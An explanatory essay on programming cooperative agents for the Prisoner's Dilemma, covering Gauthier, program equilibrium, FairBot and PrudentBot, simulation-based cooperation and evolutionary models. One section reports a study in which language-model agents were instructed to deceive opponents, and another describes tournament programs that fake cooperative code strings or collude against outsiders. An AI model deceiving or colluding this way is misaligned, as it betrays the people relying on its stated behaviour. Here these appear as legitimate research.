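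This disagreement depends heavily on the word "naive". An unconditional cooperator might be a fool, a saint or a child, and the payoff table is the same in each case. The reciprocal cooperator even passes the minimum test of impartiality suggested earlier. Its rule names nobody, and its author could accept everyone else using it, since they would all get 2. I think most people would still side with Gauthier about the child, which suggests that the test is too weak.

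Gauthier's wording is compatible both with a program that cooperates with unconditional cooperators and with one that does not. In one passage MacIntosh quotes, the just person complies with fair principles when dealing with people he believes to be "similarly disposed". Strictly speaking, an unconditional cooperator is not similarly disposed, because its cooperation has no conditions. In another passage, the constrained maximizer cooperates whenever she expects the joint practice to be beneficial, which would include dealings with an unconditional cooperator. A programmer has to choose between these readings, because the program must return a move when the partner always cooperates.

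Anyone who agrees with Gauthier can also write the disapproval into a program. Philipps gives a third-level rule that defects on the reciprocal cooperator and cooperates with everyone else. The rule is not viable as it stands, because unconditional defectors score 3 points against it every time, and he suggests that it would have to specialise and rely on others for support. A more cautious version would cooperate conditionally and also refuse to cooperate with anyone who exploits the naive. It would score 2, 1, 2 and 1 against the four types in the table. When it meets a reciprocal cooperator, both score one point less than if they had cooperated.

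### Is it rational to act on the disposition?

MacIntosh objects to the idea of constraint itself. He asks what kind of thing the constrained maximizer's disposition is, and finds two answers in Gauthier's book.

It could be a mechanism, such as a strong habit, a hypnotic compulsion or psychological hard wiring, that makes her cooperate whatever she prefers at the time. Such a mechanism would constrain her, but the cooperation it caused would be neither rational nor fully voluntary. Gauthier himself defines a rational choice as one that best satisfies the chooser's present preferences, and she would prefer to defect.

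Alternatively, it could be a preference. She might have come to want to cooperate with people who want the same, more than she wants the extra point. Her cooperation is then rational and voluntary but unconstrained, because she is doing what she most wants to do. Gauthier wanted cooperation to be rational, voluntary and constrained, and neither answer allows all three.

The trouble is clearest if the players move in turn. Your partner has recognised you as a constrained maximizer and has already cooperated, so you would now get 3 points by dropping your disposition and defecting. But if you could drop it, your partner would have foreseen this and defected, so you have a strong reason to want a disposition you can't drop. MacIntosh accepts that this makes it rational to acquire the disposition, but denies that it makes the later act of cooperating rational.

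Outside the game, it looks weak to infer that an act is rational because it was rational to acquire the disposition to do it. Suppose a rich eccentric pays you £10,000 to let him hypnotise you so that, for the next week, you throw your hat into the nearest river whenever you hear a bell. Taking the money may be sensible, but it doesn't follow that throwing away your hat is sensible when the bell rings. Gauthier's case is a little better, because your partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates because of what you are going to do, whereas the eccentric pays for the hypnosis and doesn't care about the hat.

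Gauthier responded by applying the test of rationality to dispositions and judging each choice by the disposition it comes from. The philosopher Richmond Campbell defended this order. He argued that if you judge acts first, you end up with the straightforward maximizer's disposition and get 1 point when you could have had 2, so that standard defeats itself. MacIntosh replied that Campbell's order has the opposite defect, because it recommends the best disposition but then recommends acts that are not the best available.

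MacIntosh's own solution is to change what you want. Suppose you acquire a preference, worth 1.5 points to you, for cooperating with people who have the same preference. With such a partner, cooperation is now worth 3.5 and exploitation only 3. Making the change is rational by your old preferences because it gets you the 2 points for mutual cooperation instead of the 1 for mutual defection. Cooperating is then rational by your new preferences. You can also make the change on your own without risk if you can tell who shares the preference, because you still defect against everyone else. He thinks this is an advantage over the philosopher Edward McClennen's proposal that rational players should resolve to cooperate and keep to it. A resolution leaves you preferring to defect, so it gives you no reason to cooperate when the time comes.

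He deliberately made the preference depend on what the partner prefers rather than on what the partner does. Two players who each cooperated if and only if the other did could wait forever for each other's decision, and the conditional cooperator in code has this problem.

Gauthier might not want to accept MacIntosh's solution, because two people with the new preference are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each now ranks mutual cooperation first. The penalty for exploiting a fraternity brother had the same effect.

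A program is a mechanism and, unlike a person, has no second set of preferences that might conflict with its rule when it has to act. A program that cooperates conditionally can pass up a third point in the payoff table without any puzzle about its state of mind. MacIntosh's dilemma therefore doesn't affect the claim about programming, but it applies in full when someone uses the program's score to persuade a human egoist. She can agree that she would do better if she were like the program and still ask why she should cooperate once her partner has cooperated.

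### Can agents see one another's principles?

All of this assumes that a player can find out what principle the other follows. Ken Binmore has objected that real people can't read one another's dispositions in the way Gauthier's argument requires. People do judge character, but they also have an interest in appearing more trustworthy than they are.

*Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that explanations in which evolution gives cooperators a visible mark, such as an honest face or a blush, must fail. If a mark persuades others to cooperate, an honest bearer earns 2 and a defector with the same mark earns 3, so the mark is worth most to those who fake it. As fakes spread, the mark stops being evidence that its bearer will cooperate.

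The same paper also claims that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent. Two of Philipps's first-level rules illustrate the problem. Suppose one agent does the same as the other player, the second does the opposite, and each correctly predicts the other's move. The first rule requires the two moves to match, and the second requires them to differ. No pair of moves satisfies both, so at least one prediction must be wrong or missing. Programs therefore can't all predict one another, however clever they are, if any kind of rule is allowed.

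This doesn't rule out the conditional cooperator, but it means a builder can't just stipulate that all agents are transparent and then admit any program to the tournament. The paper goes on to offer a consistent model of partial transparency that does produce conditional cooperation. Gauthier's translucent people are not perfectly predictable either, so the inconsistency does not affect his formula with *p* and *q*. Binmore's doubt about the size of *p*/*q* remains.

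Programs can be more open than people, since a programmer can publish an agent's code for others to inspect. But the tournament organiser then has to guarantee that the published code is the code that plays. Otherwise an entrant could publish the code of a conditional cooperator and run an unconditional defector, which would collect 3 points from every agent that cooperated because of the published code.

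## Getting programs that read each other to reach a decision

The conditional cooperator's rule begins "if the other player will cooperate with me", so a working program needs some way of finding that out. The obvious way is to run the other player's code and copy the result:

```
run the other player's program, with my program as its partner
return whatever move it returns
```

Running the opponent's program works against an unconditional cooperator or an unconditional defector, because both return a move at once. But a program that does this never returns a move against a copy of itself. The first copy runs the second, which runs the first, and so on until the computer runs out of memory.

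The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if two players each imitate the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy their rules, and nothing in the rules selects one of them. Tidier code wouldn't settle which outcome the players reach.

Two reciprocal cooperators have a further problem, because each one's decision depends on how the other treats both cooperators and defectors. A builder could avoid the endless loop by running the partner first against an unconditional cooperator and then an unconditional defector. A conditional cooperator passes both tests. A reciprocal cooperator fails the first, because it exploits the unconditional cooperator. Two reciprocal cooperators that test each other this way will both defect and get 1 each, which is the stalemate that Philipps expected.

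Responding to the other player's rule at a higher level only postpones the failure to decide. Two Bullies stuck in Chicken can reach a decision if one adopts a second-level rule that is tough with ordinary Bullies, but they get stuck again if the other adopts the same rule. Philipps found that undecidable pairings become more common as both players move to higher levels.

### Comparing the text of the programs

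The earliest solution does without prediction altogether:

```
if the other player's code is identical to mine:
    return "cooperate"
otherwise:
    return "defect"
```

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces this program to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at it again in 2004. The program needs access to its own text, which it can get even if nobody supplies it. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) reports that Howard wrote a program in BASIC that printed "Same Program" when he fed it a copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise.

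Suppose your partner submits the program above. If you submit it too, you both get 2. If you submit anything else, your partner defects and you get at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

So a program can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without losing a point to a defector. This doesn't refute the usual argument for defection, which holds the other player's move fixed.

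Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for these games, so they have as many unattractive equilibria as repeated games do. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gave the example of one player who always cooperates while the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the first player averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. If each program defects whenever the other player submits a different program, the exploited player still does better by keeping its own.

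The main weakness of comparing texts is that equivalent programs can look different. Howard himself noticed that adding a few spaces would make a program count as a different type of player. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), the logician Andrew Critch makes the same point about comments, which don't affect what the code does. Two people who independently write code for the same principle will almost certainly produce programs that defect on each other. Comparing what the programs do would be fairer, but van der Hoek and colleagues note that this problem is undecidable, meaning no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

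Looser textual checks are easy to abuse. Filan took part in a tournament where many programs cooperated if they found a string in the other program's code that seemed to guarantee cooperation. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament whose winner, he thought, contained the words other programs were looking for and defected anyway. Programs that recognise each other by their text can also collude against outsiders as easily as they can form a moral community. Each entrant in Filan's tournament could submit up to three programs, and he realised afterwards that he should have written two of them to cooperate with his third and defect against everyone else.

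### A default for players with the same rule

Philipps's own suggestion was to leave the rules alone and add a default for cases they don't settle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it could look like this:

```
if my rule settles what to do:
    return that move
otherwise, if the other player has the same rule:
    return "cooperate"
otherwise:
    return "defect"
```

(Philipps covered only players with the same rule, so the last line is a cautious choice for the remaining cases.) With this default, two reciprocal cooperators get 2 each.

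Philipps first considered Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that everyone could follow. This doesn't rule out mutual defection, because two prisoners can both confess without contradiction, even though they serve longer sentences than if both had stayed silent. He settled instead for "Birds of a feather flock together", a principle he considered typical of professional ethics and morally ambiguous. It would also make two Bullies in Chicken spare each other while still bullying everyone else.

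The default works only if a program can detect when its rule has failed to reach a decision. A program stuck in an endless loop can't report that it is stuck, so the builder must add a time limit or work out the undecided cases beforehand. The program must also detect when two rules are the same. This is easy in Philipps's notation, where the reciprocal cooperator is DCDD whatever language its author used, but harder for most programs, which aren't written as four-letter codes.

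Danielson had already proposed a more restricted rule for matching players in his 1992 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he built approximations of both the conditional and the reciprocal cooperator that cooperate with their own copies. His approximation of the conditional cooperator still couldn't reach a decision with some possible partners.

### Searching for a proof

A more general method is to reason about the other program without running it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the simplest program of this kind FairBot:

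```
if there is a proof that the other player will cooperate with me:
    return "cooperate"
otherwise:
    return "defect"
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, since logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no player can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when the other player will cooperate.

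Two FairBots can reach a decision because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Without the theorem, they would seem to get stuck too, because to prove that the second will cooperate, the first would seem to need a proof that the second will find a proof about the first, and so on.

Löb's theorem concerns the claim "if P is provable, then P is true". Although this means only that proofs of P are reliable, the axioms can prove it only for statements P that they can already prove. For example, if P is "0 = 1", the claim is equivalent to saying that the axioms are consistent. By Löb's theorem, axioms that proved this would also prove that 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

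The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true".

1. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P is true".
2. Suppose L is provable. Then it is also provable that L is provable. Putting this together with L gives a proof of P.
3. By the assumption, P is then true. So if L is provable, P is true.
4. That is exactly what L states, so steps 2 and 3 are a proof of L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

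The axioms are strong enough to carry out all four steps themselves, so they prove P.

Let P be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If P is provable, each FairBot has a proof that the other will cooperate, so its code makes it cooperate, and P is true. The axioms can prove this implication from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P. Both FairBots' proof searches therefore succeed, and each gets 2. Vladimir Slepnev first found this result in an unpublished draft. The two programs needn't share any text, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate.

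Oesterheld stresses in the interview that it matters which move depends on a proof and which is the default. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Löb's theorem also applies to two copies of this program, so they both defect. Cooperating by default can therefore lead to a worse outcome than defecting by default.

The outcome is harder to work out when FairBot meets this mirror image of itself. It was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved it for programs that search for proofs up to the same maximum length. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so either both programs find the proof they are looking for or neither does. If both did, FairBot would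 cooperate with a defector, which is impossible. So neither finds a proof, and FairBot defects and gets 3 while its mirror image cooperates and gets 0.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, as Gauthier's conditional cooperator does. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste of points and add a second test:

```
if there is a proof that the other player will cooperate with me
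and a proof that it will defect on an unconditional defector:
    return "cooperate"
otherwise:
    return "defect"
```

This program is called PrudentBot. An unconditional cooperator passes the first test but fails the second because it also cooperates with defectors, so PrudentBot defects against it and takes the 3 points, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests, so two PrudentBots avoid the stalemate between two reciprocal cooperators. They avoid it because each tests how its partner treats PrudentBot itself, which can be proved using Löb's theorem, rather than how its partner treats someone already committed to cooperating, a test that another exploiter fails.

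The second test needs slightly stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that the defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that FairBot defects. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test with the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

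The second test's use of a third party also matters. Barasz and colleagues studied agents whose moves depend only on what they can prove about other players' moves. They showed that any such agent that never considers third parties can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with unconditional cooperators.

### The cost of proof

No program can search through every possible proof, so a usable FairBot needs a limit on its search. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs, and two limited FairBots still cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if those limits differ.

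A limit on proof length creates a new difficulty with partners that cooperate because a search failed. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its partner is FairBot's mirror image, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. This program always cooperates with FairBot, but to establish this, FairBot has to prove that the program's search fails. Proving that there is no proof shorter than a million symbols may itself take more than a million symbols. Whether such a proof fits within the limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic, so nobody knows whether FairBot cooperates with this harmless partner or exploits it.

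Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months. However, the researchers proved theorems about what the programs would do instead of running them, because the proof searches would take far too long. This makes it a weak demonstration by the checklist's third requirement, a program that runs. Barasz and colleagues partly meet this requirement with a program that uses the logical definitions of two such programs to calculate how they will play, without searching through proofs.

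The partner's code may also be too obscure to prove anything about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a large neural network. Filan thinks of the proofs as standing in for well-founded beliefs about other agents, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem applies to those beliefs too. That result would be much more useful, but the theorem depends on exact rules of proof, and a belief that is only very likely to be true doesn't obviously obey them.

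### Simulating with a chance of stopping

A small change to the copying program at the start of this section stops the endless loop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise running the other program:

```
with probability 0.1:
    return "cooperate"
otherwise:
    run the other player's program, with my program as its partner
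    return whatever move it returns
```

When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The program running it copies that move, as does each program back up the chain, so the original program cooperates too, and both players always get 2.

The chain contains 10 programs on average, counting the original, because each has a 10% chance of being the last. About 1% of chains have more than 44 programs. Lowering the chance of being last to 1% raises the average length to 100.

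The probability of outright cooperation should be low because defectors benefit from it. Against an unconditional defector, this program cooperates a tenth of the time and averages 0.9, while the defector averages 1.2. If the probability of outright cooperation is *e*, a defector averages 3*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*. A partner who cooperates gets 2, so defecting is no better than cooperating as long as *e* is at most one half. Oesterheld compares the program to Tit for Tat, whose opening cooperation similarly lowers its payoff against a defector.

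The method only needs to run the other program, so it can handle code that nobody understands. It does much worse with more players. In a three-player game, each program may have to simulate two others. With a stopping probability of 0.1, each simulation then starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the tenth generation has about 357. Cooper and colleagues later showed that simulating programs can achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem if the players share a source of random numbers, but not if each has only its own.

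These are the average scores of four of the programs, with an outright-cooperation probability of 0.1 for the simulating program:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Exact copy | Rewritten copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text comparison** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Simulation** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |

Programs that use different methods can still cooperate. Oesterheld proved that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other, although one searches for proofs and the other tosses a weighted coin. The simulating program occasionally cooperates with an unconditional defector, so PrudentBot cooperates with it only if PrudentBot is adjusted to accept a partner that defects against defectors at least 90 per cent of the time. The text-comparing program cooperates with none of these programs.

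### Is it safe to exploit an unconditional cooperator?

The table seems to favour PrudentBot, which scores at least as well as the others in every column, but in the interview Oesterheld gives a purely strategic reason for caution. Someone who understands these games might choose at random between submitting an unconditional cooperator and a program that first checks how you treat unconditional cooperators. If your program meets an unconditional cooperator, the encounter may be part of that check.

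Let *s* be the probability that your partner submits the checking program, which cooperates only if you pass its check. If you exploit unconditional cooperators, you get 3 from them and 1 from the checking program, an average of 3 − 2*s*. If you cooperate with both, you get 2. Exploiting gives the higher average only if *s* is less than one half.

Filan replied that people who enter real tournaments often write bad programs, and a strategic player will want to take advantage of them. Oesterheld largely agreed about tournaments, guessing that perhaps 30 per cent of entries do nothing useful. So the highest-scoring way to treat an unconditional cooperator depends on who wrote it, which may not be clear from its code. Someone who thinks it wrong to exploit the naive will still think so even if *s* is small, though, because their objection isn't about points.

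All these methods also require the visible program to be the one that plays. Suppose each player can always swap their program for one that makes any move they like, and the other player's program cannot detect the change. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium in which neither player randomises then has the same outcome as such an equilibrium of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. Testing a program on a few sample partners is not enough to prevent such swaps if the program can tell the real game from the tests.

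### Language models as readers and authors

Until recently, people had to write these programs by hand and usually studied them by proving theorems. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read such programs and write their own.

For the reading test, the researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. They gave a model the code of one strategy and asked it to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. They removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names so that a model couldn't rely on recognising the words "Tit for Tat". OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88 per cent correct. It still got 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on strategies that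 use random numbers.

These scores are good, but the test is easier than the task a conditional cooperator faces. An unconditional cooperator, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger all cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator, so all three get the same label. A model could get a perfect score without identifying which of them retaliate. A better test for this purpose would also cover what each strategy does against a defector.

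In the writing experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could read its opponent's code while playing. The agents then saw each other's programs and the results, and rewrote their own. This happened ten times per run, with ten runs for each pairing.

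The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three types generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent, which lost some points to the other two types, but not many.

The programs used their opponent's code most in the first of the ten versions, and much less after that. The agents still paid attention to each other. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, classified only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. But the agents now read each other's programs between games, and the programs themselves became simpler, mostly variants of Tit for Tat that responded to the history of play.

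That was a sensible choice, because in a ten-round game a program can reward and punish its partner without predicting anything. It also means the experiment provides little evidence about whether language models would find a way out of the mutual-prediction loop. Researchers could test this by having the agents write programs for a one-shot game, where there are no earlier moves to copy.

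## Testing agents in a changing population

In the payoff table for the four one-shot agents, the reciprocal cooperator had the highest average because it scored 3 points against every unconditional cooperator. The unconditional cooperators averaged only 1. If people drop programs that score badly, unconditional cooperators will become rare and the reciprocal cooperator will lose its advantage. A tournament with a fixed list of entrants can't show this. To show that morality is advantageous, a builder has to let the number of each kind of agent change with its score and check whether the moral agent still does well once the lowest-scoring agents are gone.

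Axelrod did this with the entries to his second tournament, making each program more or less common according to its score. Among the top programs, only the one that had finished eighth was not nice. It lasted several hundred generations by exploiting weaker entries, but it declined once they died out and had almost disappeared by the thousandth generation.

### The replicator rule

Replicator dynamics is the usual way to model such changes. In each generation, every type of agent gets a new share of the population:

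new share = old share × score ÷ average score

A type that scores 10 per cent above the average grows by 10 per cent. The growth can represent either reproduction or people copying programs that do well.

Suppose the four one-shot agents start with 25 per cent each. The unconditional cooperators score 1, the unconditional defectors 1.5, the conditional cooperators 1.75 and the reciprocal cooperators 2. The average is 1.5625, so the unconditional cooperators' new share is 25 × 1 ÷ 1.5625 = 16 per cent. The others get 24, 28 and 32 per cent. The scores then have to be worked out again, because every agent now meets a different mix of partners:

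| Generation | Unconditional cooperators | Unconditional defectors | Conditional cooperators | Reciprocal cooperators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.56 |
| **1** | 16% | 24% | 28% | 32% | 1.56 |
| **2** | 9.0% | 20.2% | 31.5% | 39.3% | 1.62 |
| **3** | 4.5% | 14.8% | 35.0% | 45.8% | 1.71 |
| **5** | 0.9% | 5.4% | 39.8% | 53.9% | 1.89 |
| **10** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 42.2% | 57.6% | 2.00 |

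The reciprocal cooperator's lead over the conditional cooperator always equals the share of unconditional cooperators, so it shrinks from 0.25 points to almost nothing. After that, both types score 2 and their shares stop changing.

These results assume that two reciprocal cooperators can agree to cooperate. If they both defect, a reciprocal cooperator starts with a score of 1.75, the same as the conditional cooperator. In the next generation, the reciprocal cooperator's score falls to 1.625 while the conditional cooperator's stays at 1.75. The reciprocal cooperator never catches up, because it now outscores the conditional cooperator only when unconditional cooperators outnumber reciprocal ones.

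The sizes of the payoffs affect the speed of these changes. If 10 points are added to every payoff, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the shares after one generation are 23.8, 24.9, 25.4 and 25.9 per cent. The mathematician Hauert gives a continuous-time version, in which a type's share changes at a rate equal to the share multiplied by the difference between the type's score and the average score. Adding a constant to every payoff has no effect in this version because it doesn't change that difference. He applies it to a population of only unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The cooperators die out because they always score below the average.

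### Do rabbits feed the foxes?

Danielson's defence of the reciprocal cooperator was that tolerating naive cooperators keeps defectors alive, as leaving rabbits in a field feeds the foxes. The replicator rule makes it possible to test this. In a second run, conditional cooperators replace all the reciprocal cooperators, so they start with half the population and nobody except the defectors exploits the naive:

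| Generation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defectors, with reciprocal cooperators** | 25% | 24% | 14.8% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| **Defectors, without them** | 25% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 11.4% | 2.4% |
| **Naive cooperators, with reciprocal cooperators** | 25% | 16% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| **Naive cooperators, without them** | 25% | 23.1% | 20.5% | 19.1% | 18.2% |

Defectors die out in both runs, though Danielson is right that they last longer when unconditional cooperators survive. Without reciprocal cooperators, a defector outscores a conditional cooperator only while unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. That can't last, because as long as there are any defectors, unconditional cooperators score less than conditional ones and decline relative to them. Reciprocal cooperators therefore get rid of the defectors a few generations sooner, but they do so by eliminating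 all the unconditional cooperators, most of whom would otherwise have survived.

Philipps objected to the argument regardless of whether it works. He thought it was closely related to Bentham's defence of usury, which he said was structured like a theodicy because it treats an evil as a means to some good. He wrote that Bentham's type of argument was still important, since many people despised neo-Nazis but were happy to have them do the dirty work. As for deducing morality from rationality, he thought that a state that considered itself bound by principles of pure reason would have given up being a moral entity.

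The naive players' share of the population can fall without anyone dying. If the rule represents imitation, they learn to be more careful, which sounds much more like education than extermination. This makes the policy less horrible, but it leaves out people who can't learn, such as a child or someone with dementia, who won't become a conditional cooperator after losing enough points.

### How naive cooperators drift back

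Danielson's better argument concerns what happens after the defectors have gone. In a population of only conditional cooperators, everyone scores 2. An unconditional cooperator who joins them also scores 2, so selection does not remove it. In a finite population, the number of such newcomers can rise or fall by chance, which biologists call drift. In a population of 100, the descendants of a single newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage have a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over.

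If unconditional cooperators drift above half the population, a defector that arrives then will score more than 2 and spread. Similar patterns appear in repeated games, where the simulations summarized in Runestone Academy's *Conclusions*, part of an online textbook, suggest that nicer strategies can invade a population of defectors, but defectors can invade a population that is too nice.

Naive cooperators can't drift into a population of reciprocal cooperators. The first one scores 0 because everyone exploits it, and under the replicator rule its share falls to almost nothing in one generation. Keeping naive cooperators out protects the population from defectors, though not permanently. A conditional cooperator scores 2 among reciprocal cooperators, so it can drift in. If conditional cooperators happen to replace all the reciprocal ones, naive cooperators can then drift in.

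### Breeding new rules

The replicator rule only changes the shares of types that are already present. If the builder forgot to include a reciprocal cooperator, none will ever appear. A genetic algorithm avoids this limit by breeding new rules from old ones, as Philipps did on paper with his four-letter codes.

First, someone has to write each rule as a string of fixed length. Runestone Academy's *Simulating Evolution of Cooperation* does this for agents in a repeated game that respond to the other player's last two moves. Such an agent needs a reply for seven situations: the first round, two possible histories in the second round, and four possible histories after that. Seven letters therefore describe the whole rule, and there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules:

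| Other's last two moves | none | C | D | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| **Unconditional defector** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **First offspring** | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| **Second offspring** | D | D | D | C | D | C | D |

The program creates the two offspring by crossover, cutting both parents after the third letter and swapping the ends. The first offspring plays Tit for Tat for two rounds and then always defects. The second defects twice and then plays Tit for Tat. A genetic algorithm usually starts with random strings, lets them play, chooses parents in proportion to their scores, crosses them and occasionally changes a letter at random. Repeating these steps over many generations may produce rules that nobody wrote.

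The computer scientist Golbeck bred strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in this way to test the hypothesis that populations evolve to defend themselves against defectors and to cooperate with other cooperators, and the results strongly supported it. These are roughly the abilities of a conditional cooperator, and it is encouraging that they evolved without anyone programming them. However, breeding can also produce exploitative strategies. When Axelrod bred strategies against a fixed set of opponents in 1987, some runs produced rules that outscored Tit for Tat by identifying which opponents they could exploit.

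### Competing preferences

A rule that evolved for one game is usually useless in another. "Copy the last move", for example, means nothing when agents have to divide a cake. Agents can instead inherit preferences. In the models Alger (2023) describes in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, an agent's preferences determine its behaviour, which in turn determines how well it reproduces. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* gives a reason why evolution might favour preferences. If every extra rule carries a penalty, an agent that faces many different situations may do better with one set of preferences than with a separate rule for each.

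The economist David Levine proposed preferences that depend on how altruistic the other player seems. In a simple version, each agent has a level of altruism and weights the other player's points by the average of their two levels. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that weights its partner's points by *w* values mutual cooperation at 2 + 2*w* and exploitation at 3, so it cooperates with a cooperator if *w* is at least one half. Two agents with a level of 0.4 will therefore defect on each other, but either would cooperate with an agent whose level is 0.6.

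Many reciprocal preferences of this general kind can survive evolutionary pressure. The economists Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan conjectured that fewer would survive if they had to compete with one another. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, tested this with evolving populations of agents in several games. He confirmed that reciprocity is necessary for the best level of cooperation but not sufficient, and found three patterns:

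- In some populations, agents raced to the "moral high ground". The example above suggests how this might start, since an agent can win over partners by being more altruistic than they are.
- In others, preferences went through unstable cycles.
- When Danielson programmed explicit mechanisms of reciprocity, some cooperators exploited others and hierarchies formed.

Danielson concluded that societies built around reciprocity are likely to be complex, less than optimal and resistant to change. This result is much less tidy than his 1992 book had suggested, and it weakens the hope that selection will find a single best cooperative agent. It is also hard to check, because the CoMSES catalogue of computational models reports that it could not find the code, which Danielson wrote in a version of the programming language Scheme.

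### Inferring what others value

In the one-shot game, agents had direct access to one another's principles. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that has to infer them from behaviour. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It adds to its own payoff the payoff of each other player, multiplied by the probability that this player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator:

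value to me = my payoff + (your payoff × my belief that you are like me)

Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator who can give up 1 point so that Alice gets 3. Bayesian Reciprocators start with a belief of 0.5 that another player is like them, so giving is worth −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 to Bob, and he gives. If his belief falls below one third, he keeps his points.

Bob revises his belief by Bayes' rule, which compares how likely each type of player would be to act as Alice did. Suppose she could also be Selfish (caring only about her own payoff) or Altruistic (valuing everyone's payoff equally), with a probability of 0.25 each. If she has the first turn and keeps her points, only the Selfish type would have done so deliberately. With an error rate of 2.5 per cent, Bob's belief that she is like him falls to about 0.02. But if Bob kept his own points first, another Bayesian Reciprocator would also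 refuse to give him anything, so her refusal raises his belief to about 0.66.

To tell these cases apart, Bob needs to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. This resembles the endless loop between programs that simulate each other. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid it by having both players use the beliefs an outsider would form from everything they have both seen.

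The researchers tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in randomly generated games, so that no decision came up twice. Each game had two or three players, one of whom could accept a loss to give another a larger benefit. In populations of ten, the Selfish type did best when each pair played only one or two games, and the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type when they played three or more. With nine games per pair, it beat the Selfish type as long as fewer than 30 per cent of moves were errors. The researchers measured how common each type was in the long run because the population can cycle between types instead of settling on one. This can happen when a newcomer that does just as well as the current type opens the way for a third.

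The Bayesian Reciprocator also did well when players met only once, provided others could watch. Errors in observing actions did more damage than errors in carrying them out. Even when everything was public, the Selfish type won if the share of wrong observations reached 7.5 per cent, because players who had seen different things still assumed they had seen the same thing.

The Bayesian Reciprocator played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in populations of 100. Its rivals included Tit for Tat, an extortionate strategy, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and otherwise changes it. The Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. The simpler cooperative strategies failed completely when more than 10 per cent of moves were errors, but the Bayesian Reciprocator could handle two to three times as many errors.

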